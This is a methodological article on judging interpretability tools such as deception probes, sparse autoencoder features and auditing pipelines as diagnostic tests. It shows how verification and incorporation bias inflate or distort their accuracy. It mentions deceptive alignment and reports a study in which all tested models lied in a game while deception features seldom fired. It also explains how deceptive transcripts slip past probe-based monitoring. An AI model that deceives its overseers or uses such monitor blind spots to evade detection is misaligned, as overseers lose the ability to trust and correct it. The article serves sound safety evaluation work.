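# Verification bias and incorporation bias in judging interpretability findings

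## Interpretability tools as diagnostic tests

Verification bias and incorporation bias are two errors in studies of test accuracy. Verification bias arises when investigators establish the truth mainly for the cases that the test picked out. Incorporation bias arises when investigators use the test's own result to help decide what counts as the truth. Medical researchers described both errors decades ago, but neither is specific to medicine.

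Verification bias and incorporation bias can arise in interpretability research. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe interpretability as trying to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary evaluation looks only at outputs. Much of the motive is safety. They argue that behavioural safeguards work poorly against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Researchers therefore want instruments that can detect such an aim, or a single act of deception, from the model's internals. Anyone who says such an instrument works is claiming that its results agree with some separate check of the truth, as a physician does about a blood test.

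### The tools

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment in the text. Most interpretability tools start from these lists.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the activations each one produces, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula then gives new text a score, and a score above a threshold the researchers choose is a positive result.

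A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that seems to stand for something, such as refusing a request. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) outlines the method. A separate network takes in a vector of N activations and reconstructs it through a hidden layer with more than N units, under a constraint that keeps most of those units inactive at any one time. Researchers then treat the hidden layer as a dictionary of concepts, and a person or another model labels each unit after looking at the texts that activate it. To use a labelled feature as a test, researchers run the model on a transcript and count strong activation as a positive result.

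Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that chooses the masculine Spanish article for "the doctor", and a neuron that seems to explain the choice. To count as a doctor detector, the neuron must activate whenever the text refers to a doctor and stay inactive otherwise. If all the doctors in the available data are men and all the men are doctors, "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot show which label is correct.

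An activation verbaliser is a language model trained or prompted to describe another model's activations in words. Its output for one transcript might be a sentence about a plan to hide an error. To turn that output into a test result, a person or a grading model has to apply a rule, such as counting any mention of concealment as positive.

An auditing agent is a language model instructed to investigate another model and report what it finds. It can converse with that model and may also be able to use probes, features or a verbaliser. An evaluator could count the report as positive if the agent alleges any hidden objective, or only if it names a particular one. The same reports can yield quite different accuracy figures under the two rules.

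### Index test, target condition and reference standard

Medicine's terms for evaluating diagnostic tests apply to interpretability tools with little adjustment. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting checklist for accuracy studies, calls the test under evaluation the index test. The target condition is what the index test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether that condition is present, and it should be called a "gold standard" only if it makes no errors. In an example from *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013), a patient who cannot fully straighten an injured elbow is positive on the index test, a fracture is the target condition, and an X-ray is the reference standard.

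A deception probe is the index test, and deception in the transcript is the target condition. The reference standard might be a careful reading by people who know the facts, or an experiment that establishes whether the model gives the true answer in another setting. If the model is a model organism, meaning that researchers deliberately trained it to have a known behaviour, they can use the record of its training.

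These standards can all be wrong. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* notes that medical investigators can seldom determine the target condition with certainty, so a study measures how well the index test and the reference standard agree. Inferring accuracy from that agreement requires a further assumption. The assumption is larger for deception than for a broken elbow, because two careful readers may disagree about what deception is, as well as about whether a given transcript contains it.

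### The two-by-two table

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which show the behaviour its users care about. It flags 150 transcripts, 60 of them correctly. The tool is the index test, so a flagged transcript counts as positive and an unflagged one as negative. Assume for now that every transcript also has a result from a perfect reference standard.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
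|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Unflagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures come out of the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target condition that the test flags: 60/100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the target condition that the test leaves unflagged: 810/900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the target condition: 60/150, or 40%.

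Sensitivity and specificity each use the numbers in one column, while positive predictive value uses those in the top row. A team that checks only the 150 flagged transcripts can therefore calculate positive predictive value exactly. It cannot calculate sensitivity, because it doesn't know about the 40 missed transcripts, or specificity, because it doesn't know how many harmless transcripts the tool did not flag.

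The overall share of correct verdicts is a poor guide. In the example, the tool is right 870 times out of 1,000, or 87%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 90%. Kohn and colleagues decline to use this measure because, if one person in a thousand has a disease, a test that always comes back negative is right 99.9% of the time.

They recommend likelihood ratios, which show how far a result should move one's estimate. For a positive result the ratio is

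sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.60 / 0.10 = 6.

Before the tool runs, the odds that a transcript shows the behaviour are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by six, which gives 6 to 9, the same 40% probability as before. If the behaviour occurred in one transcript per thousand, the odds after a flag would be 6 to 999, and about 0.6% of flags would be correct. In a test set that was half deceptive and half honest, 86% of flags would be correct. The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three settings.

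Some studies calculate predictive values from samples in which the investigators set the prevalence. Kohn and colleagues describe one on spinal epidural abscess, an infection near the spinal cord, and its classic triad of fever, spine pain and neurological deficit. The investigators matched 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 who did not. Five of the 63 had the triad and one of the 126 did, so the study gave a positive predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. That figure holds only where a third of the patients have an abscess, a proportion the investigators set by picking two controls for each case. A balanced benchmark for a deception probe makes the same mistake easy to make.

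Lowering the tool's threshold catches more of the 100 but also flags more of the 900. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is a common one-number summary, but it does not show how the tool performs at the threshold its users will set. Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to report their threshold and to state whether they fixed it in advance.

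### What counts as a case

The case being diagnosed is nearly always a patient in medicine, but in interpretability it may be a whole model, a transcript or a single feature. An accuracy figure for one kind of case does not apply to another.

Suppose an auditor runs the tool from the table on ten transcripts from each of several models, and flags a model if the tool flags any of its transcripts. If the tool's specificity is 90% for transcripts and its errors are independent, a model with nothing wrong with it passes all ten with probability 0.9^10, so the specificity for models is only about 35%. The figure will be different if false alarms cluster in a few models, and a study of pooled transcripts gives no way to tell whether they do. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because ten thousand transcripts from five models are only five cases when the question is whether a model has a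 hidden objective.

A feature can be either the index test or the case being tested. When researchers use a "deception feature" to sort transcripts, the feature is the index test and the transcripts are the cases. When they ask whether the label "deception" is right for that feature, the feature is the case, a correct label is the target condition, and the index test is whatever procedure supported the label. Even if an automatic labelling procedure gets 80% of labels right, it does not follow that any one of the features it labelled finds 80% of deceptive transcripts.

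A test's accuracy figures can fail to carry over even between cases of the same kind. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Lee and colleagues cite a similar 2024 result in interpretability by Kissane and colleagues, in which a refusal feature identified on chat-formatted text failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

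### Two conditions for a fair comparison

The table above is trustworthy because the example assumes that someone checked every case without error. A real study must meet two conditions before its results can be trusted in the same way.

The tool's result must not affect which cases are checked. Suppose reviewers read all 150 flagged transcripts but only a handful of the other 850. Those 850 consist of the 40 misses and the 810 transcripts that the tool correctly left unflagged, so most of each group goes unchecked. If the analysts then compute sensitivity and specificity from only the checked transcripts, their estimates will have partial verification bias, which many writers shorten to "verification bias".

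This condition is easy to break, often without anyone being careless. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a scan for distant metastases in patients with cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors can biopsy a hotspot on the scan, but if the scan is clean, they have no site to biopsy. An unflagged transcript is less of a problem because someone can still read it, though doing so is tedious. An auditor whose tools find nothing in a whole model is much closer to the doctors' position. Analysts can often correct for unchecked cases if they know how the cases to check were chosen.

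A study that checks every transcript can still be biased if a panel of experts checks the flagged transcripts and a quick automatic grader checks the unflagged ones. Treating the two checks as equivalent produces differential verification bias if they would disagree on some transcripts.

The check's verdict must not depend on the tool's result either. Kohn and colleagues hold that a positive index test should have no role in deciding whether the reference standard classifies a patient as diseased. A study that breaks this condition has incorporation bias. An obvious case is a definition of "deceptive transcript" that includes a high score on the probe. A less obvious case is having human reviewers read each transcript with the probe's score on the screen. Kohn and colleagues count such unblinded review as incorporation bias, whereas *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* lists it separately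 as diagnostic review bias, because a positive result may lead raters to search harder for disease. The broader usage suits interpretability better, because a circular definition and a visible score both let the test result influence the verdict.

A study can meet one condition and break the other. If reviewers read only the flagged transcripts but never see the tool's output, the study meets the condition on verdicts but breaks the one on checking. If they read all 1,000 transcripts with the flags showing, it meets the condition on checking but breaks the one on verdicts.

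### Medical origin

Both ideas came out of disappointment with medical tests. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests proved valueless after early optimism. They blamed studies that included too narrow a range of patients or failed to keep test readings independent of the true diagnosis. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, traces the term "work-up bias" to them and "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes, who also published a method to correct for it in 1983.

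Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, found consistent evidence that partial and differential verification change accuracy estimates. Across the sources of bias they reviewed, effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. They do not name incorporation bias among the well-supported effects, perhaps because few people have thought it worth measuring when the circularity is plain from the design.

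## Partial verification bias: what it does to accuracy estimates

Partial verification bias arises when a tool's flags influence which cases reviewers check, and analysts then count only the checked cases. *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) describes this error as the counterpart of selection bias in research on the causes of disease, because the cases in the final table are not a representative sample of the cases the tool ran on.

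### The formulas

Se and Sp are the true sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers check a flagged case with probability v1 and an unflagged one with probability v0. We assume for now that these probabilities depend only on the flag and that the reference standard is always correct.

Start with the cases that have the target condition. The tool flags a share Se of them and reviewers check a share v1 of those, so cases that are both flagged and checked make up Se·v1 of the group. The tool misses a share 1 − Se, and reviewers check v0 of those, which adds (1 − Se)·v0. Analysts who count only checked cases therefore get

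apparent sensitivity = Se·v1 / (Se·v1 + (1 − Se)·v0).

The same steps for cases without the target condition give

apparent specificity = Sp·v0 / (Sp·v0 + (1 − Sp)·v1).

If v1 equals v0, both formulas reduce to the true values, however small v1 and v0 are. A team that reads a random 5% of all transcripts gets noisy but unbiased estimates.

The size of the bias is easier to see in odds. The true odds that the tool catches a case rather than missing it are Se/(1 − Se), and the apparent odds are v1/v0 times as large. For specificity the multiplier is v0/v1. If reviewers check flagged cases ten times as often as unflagged ones, the apparent odds are ten times the true odds for sensitivity and a tenth of the true odds for specificity. The bias depends only on the ratio of the two checking rates, so reading half of the flagged transcripts and 5% of the rest produces the same bias as reading all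 of the flagged ones and 10% of the rest.

Prevalence does not appear in either formula, so a test set with more deceptive transcripts would not reduce the bias. Lu and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 500 subjects each, with prevalence ranging from 10% to 90%. When the reference standard was perfect, partial verification still biased the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the estimates had almost no correlation with prevalence.

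### A worked example

In the previous section's example of 1,000 transcripts, the tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Reviewers read all 150 flagged transcripts and a random tenth of the 850 unflagged ones. On average, those 85 unflagged transcripts include 4 of the 40 misses and 81 of the 810 harmless ones.

| Checked transcripts only | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
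|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Unflagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 64 | 171 | 235 |

Apparent sensitivity is 60/64, or about 94%, and apparent specificity is 81/171, or about 47%. The behaviour also looks more common than it is, at 64 of 235 transcripts (27%) instead of 10%.

Verification bias also distorts the likelihood ratios. A flag actually multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 6, but the checked table gives 1.8. A clean result actually multiplies them by 0.44, but the checked table gives 0.13. Someone who trusted the checked table would give flags too little weight and be too reassured by clean results, even though the tool misses 40 of every 100 deceptive transcripts.

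The diagnostic odds ratio, however, is the same in both tables because the sampling rate cancels. It is the product of the two correct cells divided by the product of the two incorrect ones, which is (60 × 810)/(90 × 40) = 13.5 in the full table and (60 × 81)/(90 × 4) = 13.5 in the checked one.

The less the reviewers look at unflagged transcripts, the further the two estimates move apart:

| Share of unflagged transcripts checked | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
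|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 90% |
| One in two | 75% | 82% |
| One in ten | 94% | 47% |
| One in a hundred | 99% | 8% |
| None | 100% | 0% |

In the last row v0 is zero, so every checked case is a flagged case. A coin toss would also get 100% and 0% under these conditions, so the two figures give no information about the tool. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes two studies with this design. Both examined the evaluation that police officers use to judge whether someone has taken drugs, and the investigators ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed it.

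Under these assumptions, if reviewers check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones, apparent sensitivity is too high and apparent specificity is too low. If a tool catches only 50% of the known deceptive transcripts in a sample weighted towards flagged cases, its true sensitivity is probably below 50%, apart from sampling error. Kohn and colleagues recommend reading flawed studies this way, since a test that looks poor despite a bias in its favour is very likely poor.

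### Why predictive values can survive

Positive predictive value is 60/150 in both the full table and the checked one. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are free of the target condition, is also the same in both, since 810/850 and 81/85 both equal 95.3%. Each predictive value uses a single row, and random sampling within a row shrinks both of its cells by the same factor. Sensitivity and specificity each use a column, which combines two rows that the reviewers sampled at different rates. Begg and Greenes' correction relies on the predictive values staying the same when sensitivity and specificity do not.

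As de Groot and colleagues point out, predictive values stay unbiased only if the decision to check depends on the index test alone. Reviewers with limited time seldom choose transcripts that way. Suppose they still read 85 unflagged transcripts but pick ones that look odd, and so find 20 of the 40 misses instead of 4. Negative predictive value drops to 65/85, or 76%. Apparent sensitivity becomes 60/80, or 75%, which is closer to the truth than the 94% from the random sample. Reviewers who found all 40 misses would get sensitivity exactly right but would put negative predictive value at 45/85, or 53%.

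UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point with an invented study of ankle injuries. Swelling is the index test and an X-ray is the reference standard. Of 128 patients without swelling, 8 have a fracture. If doctors X-ray a random half of the 128, they find 4 of the fractures and negative predictive value stays at 93.75%. In practice, doctors would skip the ankles that looked fine on other grounds, so the chapter suggests they would find 6 or 7 of the fractures, lowering negative predictive value to about 90%.

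Positive predictive value is distorted when reviewers skip some of the flags. If they dismiss 50 of the 90 false alarms at a glance and leave them out of the analysis, 60 of the remaining 100 flags are correct, and positive predictive value rises from 40% to 60%. If they instead skip flags that seem too obviously correct to need checking, positive predictive value will be too low. UCSF notes that both can happen in one study and may cancel out. In a prostate screening study that de Groot and colleagues cite, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for an ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of them never had the procedures. The reasons are unknown, so it is hard to say whether a predictive value calculated from the other 91 men would be too high or too low.

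Leaving flagged transcripts unchecked can also reverse the usual effect on specificity. A team that dismissed the same 50 false alarms but read all 850 unflagged transcripts would report a specificity of 810/850, or 95%, when the true figure is 90%. This may explain a disagreement in the medical literature. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) agrees with Kohn and colleagues that partial verification makes specificity look too low. Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* warns that specificity can also look too high, and that the direction is hard to predict. Specificity will look too low if flagged cases get more checking and nothing else affects which cases are checked. If nobody recorded how reviewers chose cases, it is safer to treat the direction as unknown.

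### Appendicitis and stroke

Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example from a study of appendicitis in children. The index test was pain in the lower right abdomen, and the reference standard was an inflamed appendix found during surgery, so all 1,366 children in the study had had the operation. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and in 95% of those without it, which gives a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 5% and a positive likelihood ratio of about 1. Kohn and colleagues conclude that a child almost had to have the pain to get the operation, not that the symptom is useless.

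The formulas above probably don't account for the whole result. If surgeons had decided on the basis of pain alone, the diagnostic odds ratio would be unbiased, and its value here of only about 1.3 would mean that the pain really is nearly useless for diagnosis. More plausibly, surgeons operated on a child without the typical pain only when other signs pointed strongly to appendicitis. Those few children would have had the disease far more often than other children without the pain, which would lower both the negative predictive value and the odds ratio. Reanalysing the 1,366 children cannot show how much of the result comes from this, because that would require data on children who never had surgery.

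In the stroke example, doctors took headache as a sign that a stroke came from bleeding rather than a blocked artery. A CT scan can tell the two apart, but in the 1980s doctors did not scan every patient, and they often ordered a scan because the patient had a headache. Panzer, Suchman and Griner (1987), in *Workup Bias in Prediction Research*, modelled how this habit would affect a study of such signs. According to Kohn and colleagues' summary, headache would look more sensitive and less specific than if it had played no part in the decision to scan.

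Panzer and colleagues also found distorted accuracy figures for other findings related to the ones that prompted the scan. The same thing can happen when several tools are scored on one set of checks. For example, reviewers might use one probe to decide which transcripts to read, and a different team might later score a second probe on those transcripts. If the two probes tend to flag the same transcripts, the second probe's figures will have much of the same bias, even though nobody used it to choose the transcripts. The second probe's sensitivity and specificity are free of this bias only if its flags are unrelated to the first probe's, both among the deceptive transcripts and among the honest ones.

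### Differential verification

Investigators who cannot give every case the preferred reference standard often use an easier one for the rest. For example, a surgeon will not remove the appendix of a child who seems well, but investigators can check a week later whether the child fell ill. Treating the two standards as equivalent causes differential verification bias when they would give different results for the same case.

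The two standards can disagree even when both are applied carefully, because they define appendicitis differently. De Groot and colleagues observe that a laboratory examination of the appendix can reveal even a small number of inflamed cells, whereas follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without treatment. The definition based on follow-up may be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to operate.

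The elbow test from the previous section comes from a study of this kind. In *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture* (2008), Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues reported on patients at five emergency departments in southwest England. They planned to X-ray every adult who could not fully straighten the injured elbow, and to telephone the others after 7 to 10 days and recall anyone who still had problems.

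Kohn and colleagues report that 647 of the 958 adults could not straighten the elbow, and all 647 had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray anyway, mostly because temporary staff misunderstood the protocol or did not know about it. X-rays found fractures in two of those 58 (3.4%), and follow-up found fractures in three of the other 253 (1.2%). Kohn and colleagues treat the 58 as a random sample and estimate that X-rays of the 253 would have found about six more fractures than follow-up did.

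| Adults | As published | With six more missed fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 311/316 = 98.4% | 311/322 = 96.6% |
| Specificity | 306/642 = 47.7% | 300/636 = 47.2% |
| Negative predictive value | 306/311 = 98.4% | 300/311 = 96.5% |

The drop of two percentage points in sensitivity more than doubles the share of fractures that the test misses, from 1.6% to 3.4%. But this estimate depends heavily on how many fractures the 58 X-rays showed. If they had shown one instead of two, the same reasoning would add about one missed fracture instead of six.

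The study also included children, and Appelboam and colleagues let clinicians decide which children to X-ray. Among the 287 children who could straighten the elbow, clinicians X-rayed 123 and found 12 fractures, almost 10%. The rate in the other 164 was probably lower, because clinicians presumably chose the children who worried them. De Groot and colleagues pooled adults and children and assumed that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to X-ray was random, which gave a corrected negative predictive value below the desired 97%. The assumption is reasonable for the adults but doubtful for the children, so the correction may well be too large.

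In the elbow study, using two standards made the test look better than it was, but it can also make a test look worse. According to Stahlmann and colleagues, the direction of the bias depends partly on how many cases get the second standard, how often that standard is wrong, and how investigators decide which cases get it.

UCSF describes a medical case for each direction. In the first, the disease can clear up by itself, so the test is counted as correct whether it comes back positive or negative. If a patient with the disease tests positive, an invasive check finds it and the result counts as a true positive. If the same patient tests negative, the disease goes away during follow-up and the result counts as a true negative.

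The chapter's example is ultrasound for intussusception, in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. Every child with a positive scan had a contrast enema, an imaging test that shows the problem directly, while doctors simply observed most of the children with negative scans. The study reported a sensitivity of 37/40 (93%) and a specificity of 104/111 (94%). The 104 children counted as true negatives included 86 whom doctors had only observed. If nine of those 86 had an intussusception that resolved unnoticed, giving every child the enema would have lowered the sensitivity to 37/49 (76%) and left the specificity almost unchanged at 93%.

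A fast-growing tumour can be too small for the invasive check to find. If the test is positive, the check finds nothing and the result counts as a false positive. If the test is negative, the tumour appears during follow-up and the result counts as a false negative. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are therefore both too low. UCSF regards this as a much smaller problem than the first.

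Unlike a disease, a transcript doesn't change over time, so the direction of the bias depends on which errors the second check makes. Suppose experts judge the 150 flagged transcripts without error and an automatic grader judges the 850 unflagged ones.

| What the grader does with the 850 unflagged transcripts | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 60% | 90% |
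| Overlooks 30 of the 40 deceptive ones | 86% | 90% |
| Finds all 40 but also calls 81 harmless ones deceptive | 33% | 89% |
| Calls all 850 harmless | 100% | 90% |

Even 81 errors hardly change specificity, because they are few compared with the 810 harmless transcripts, but they change sensitivity a great deal, because there are only 40 misses.

Analysts can produce the last row without any grader if they leave the unflagged transcripts unread and enter them in the table as harmless. This is more dangerous than leaving those transcripts out, because a sensitivity of 100% with a specificity of 90% makes the tool look excellent. A team that drops its unchecked cases and reports a sensitivity of 94% must also report a specificity of 47%, which ought to make readers suspicious.

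## Where interpretability work checks only what was flagged

Researchers who study features, transcripts or whole models can end up checking mostly the cases that a tool flagged. This causes partial verification bias only if someone uses those cases to estimate the tool's accuracy. Otherwise, no estimate is biased, but part of the tool's accuracy remains unknown.

| What the tool sorts | What it flags | What people check | What they don't learn |
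|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, using one feature | Texts on which the feature fires | Whether those texts, often only the strongest, fit the feature's label | How many texts that fit the label the feature misses |
| Transcripts, using a probe or automated judge | Transcripts that score above a threshold | Those transcripts, using a stronger reader | How many bad transcripts never reach the reader |
| Models, using a quick screen | Models with a worrying result | Those models, in depth | How many of the other models have a hidden objective |

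### Judging a feature by its strongest activations

A sparse autoencoder can yield millions of features, so researchers label each one from a small sample of text. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. In both, a language model labels a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, using five texts in one method and twenty in the other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such texts the simplest way to explain what activates part of a model, but warns that they show only correlation.

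A clear pattern in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that at first seemed related to song titles. The neuron's strongest examples from Wikipedia suggested a second, unrelated meaning, and those from a collection of books suggested a third.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises a control from the same study. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for the model's own coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Finding a pattern therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for telling the model's own coordinates from random directions. The control covered only 25 coordinates and 33 random directions in BERT's final layer, so the figures may not hold for sparse autoencoders.

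Researchers still rely on top examples. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares ways of training sparse autoencoders by sampling 100 features per method from those that pass a filter, showing GPT-4o their strongest contexts and averaging GPT-4o's scores. The average is a reasonable measure of how coherent those contexts look, and would be biased only if someone took it as a measure of how well the features work as detectors. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also labels features from top examples, but it treats the labels as reading aids, not definitive names, so it makes no accuracy claim that could be biased.

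Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked beyond the strongest activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and tested four features with simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each feature, they took about 1,000 activations of varying strength and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text fitted the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The texts with strong activations all fitted well, but those with weak activations fitted less well. For example, the bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

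Templeton and colleagues call this a test of specificity, but in diagnostic terms it measures something closer to positive predictive value. *Circuits Updates* (2024), also from Anthropic, explicitly defines specificity as the probability that the concept is present given that the feature fires.

A feature's specificity, in the medical sense, can be far higher than its positive predictive value when the concept is rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions the bridge, and a feature fires on that text and on 0.1% of the others. Its specificity is 99.9%, but only about 9% of the texts on which it fires mention the bridge.

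The test in *Scaling Monosemanticity* avoids verification bias because it measures positive predictive value, which requires only flagged cases. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves sensitivity unknown. They found sensitivity harder to measure because generating text about a concept in an unbiased way is difficult, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its label.

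A small check tested the bridge feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature fired strongly on every version. But a sentence that introduces the bridge by name is about the easiest case one could choose, so the result is little evidence that the feature also fires on passing or indirect references.

### Does a feature fire on everything its label describes?

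Studies of labels and studies of features often count the same things under different names. Suppose some texts activate a feature and some texts fit its label. Two shares describe how well the groups overlap:

| Share | As a measure of the label | As a measure of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Of the texts that activate the feature, the share that fit the label | Recall | Positive predictive value |
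| Of the texts that fit the label, the share that activate the feature | Precision | Sensitivity |

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automatic labels tend to have high recall and low precision. If a feature is treated as a test for what its label describes, this means it has good positive predictive value and poor sensitivity. The paper's example is a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the dataset, an automatic labeller will probably leave out the condition, and no text in the dataset will reveal the mistake. In an informal test on a subset of features, roughly half had almost perfect labels and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees.

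*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) seems to find the opposite problem, since labels written from top examples were too narrow and missed many weaker activations. A label can be both too narrow and too broad. Suppose a feature fires strongly on "Hello Tom" and weakly on "Hello Tim". The label "the name Tom" misses the weak activations and wrongly includes every "Tom" without a "Hello". The study's scoring could reveal the missed activations because it used texts from every tenth of the activation range. Scoring labels only on the texts with the strongest activations would have hidden them.

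Several papers give examples of features much narrower than their public labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature that responds only to "can't" but is labelled as detecting English negative contractions in general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes another with a label about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to material on the programming language Dart. Both papers use these examples to show that their own labelling methods do better, so the examples don't indicate how common such mismatches are.

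In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found misses and false alarms in features from the open model Llama 3.1. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema" in the same passage. Another, labelled "words related to coffee", fired on only two of the coffee terms they tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica".

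The coffin in the title comes from a different feature, labelled "references to coffee", which seems to respond to the letters "coff". Someone who read only its strongest examples could easily miss this, because most ordinary text with those letters is presumably about coffee. Another feature has a label about climate change but is active on more than 96% of all words and word fragments. If any activation counted as a flag, this feature would flag nearly every text, so its sensitivity would be close to 100% and its specificity close to zero.

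Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and did not estimate how often labels fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use features where safety depends on them. This is a fair objection to trusting untested labels, but it does not show that most labels are bad.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give some idea of how common poor sensitivity is. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it, including the ten that did so most strongly of all they could find. They then had a language model write ten similar texts without showing it any label for the feature. They estimated sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate the feature.

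Researchers examined 1,347 features that had scored well for interpretability, from an autoencoder with about a million features trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts meant to activate them, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Annotators compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features and not from badly written texts.

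Most of the well-labelled features did well on this test, but the results may be too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare in their sample and features that stopped firing when they shortened the examples. In the widest autoencoders, this removed 79% of features. The new texts also imitate texts on which the feature had already fired. If a "harmful request" feature never responds to some type of harmful request, that type will not be among the examples, and the language model is unlikely to write it. The test therefore provides little evidence of what share of all harmful requests the feature catches.

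Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders got larger, from 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one takes over. A "mathematics" feature might not fire on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature fires instead. The strongest examples of the mathematics feature would all be about mathematics, so they would not show that it misses algebra.

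A better way to estimate sensitivity is to choose texts by concept, without looking at whether the feature fires. Anthropic tried this in its July 2024 update. Researchers had a language model rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short snippets, then checked how often the corresponding feature was active on the relevant ones. The features did not match their loosely worded concepts perfectly, and there were signs that several features together covered a broad topic. The method needs a lot of text when a concept is rare, and the snippets contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

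*The Secret Agenda* (2025) selects cases by a model's behaviour instead of using text about a concept. It uses a game in which a model can gain by lying about its faction, and all 38 tested models lied. In the models with available sparse autoencoders, features automatically labelled as related to deception seldom fired during the lies. Since the behaviour determined which cases to examine, this is direct evidence that the features have low sensitivity, though only for one kind of lie. The same features might still have convincing top examples, such as stories about liars.

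### Transcripts that reach a stronger reader

Having a person or a powerful model read every transcript is expensive. A cheaper pipeline runs a probe or a simple automated judge on all of them and sends only the flagged ones to the person or powerful model. The first stage is then an index test, and its result determines which transcripts get the more reliable check.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive. The probe passes on 150, of which 60 are deceptive. Suppose the reader recognises 54 of those 60 and correctly clears 80 of the 90 harmless ones. The reader has caught 90% of the deceptive transcripts it received, but the pipeline has caught only 54 of 100. In general,

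pipeline sensitivity = probe sensitivity × reader sensitivity on the transcripts it receives,

which here is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. A team that gives 90% as the pipeline's detection rate has partial verification bias, because it has dropped the 40 deceptive transcripts that the probe did not pass on. Replacing the reader with a perfect one would raise the true figure only to 60%.

The same problem affects estimates of how common a behaviour is. The reader calls 64 transcripts deceptive, ten of them wrongly, which suggests a rate of 6.4% when the true rate is 10%. Changes over time are harder still to interpret. Suppose developers retrain the model and it deceives as often as before, but the probe now flags 20 of every 100 deceptive transcripts instead of 60. With the same reader, the number of deceptive transcripts confirmed per thousand falls from 54 to 18, so the behaviour seems to have become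 much rarer.

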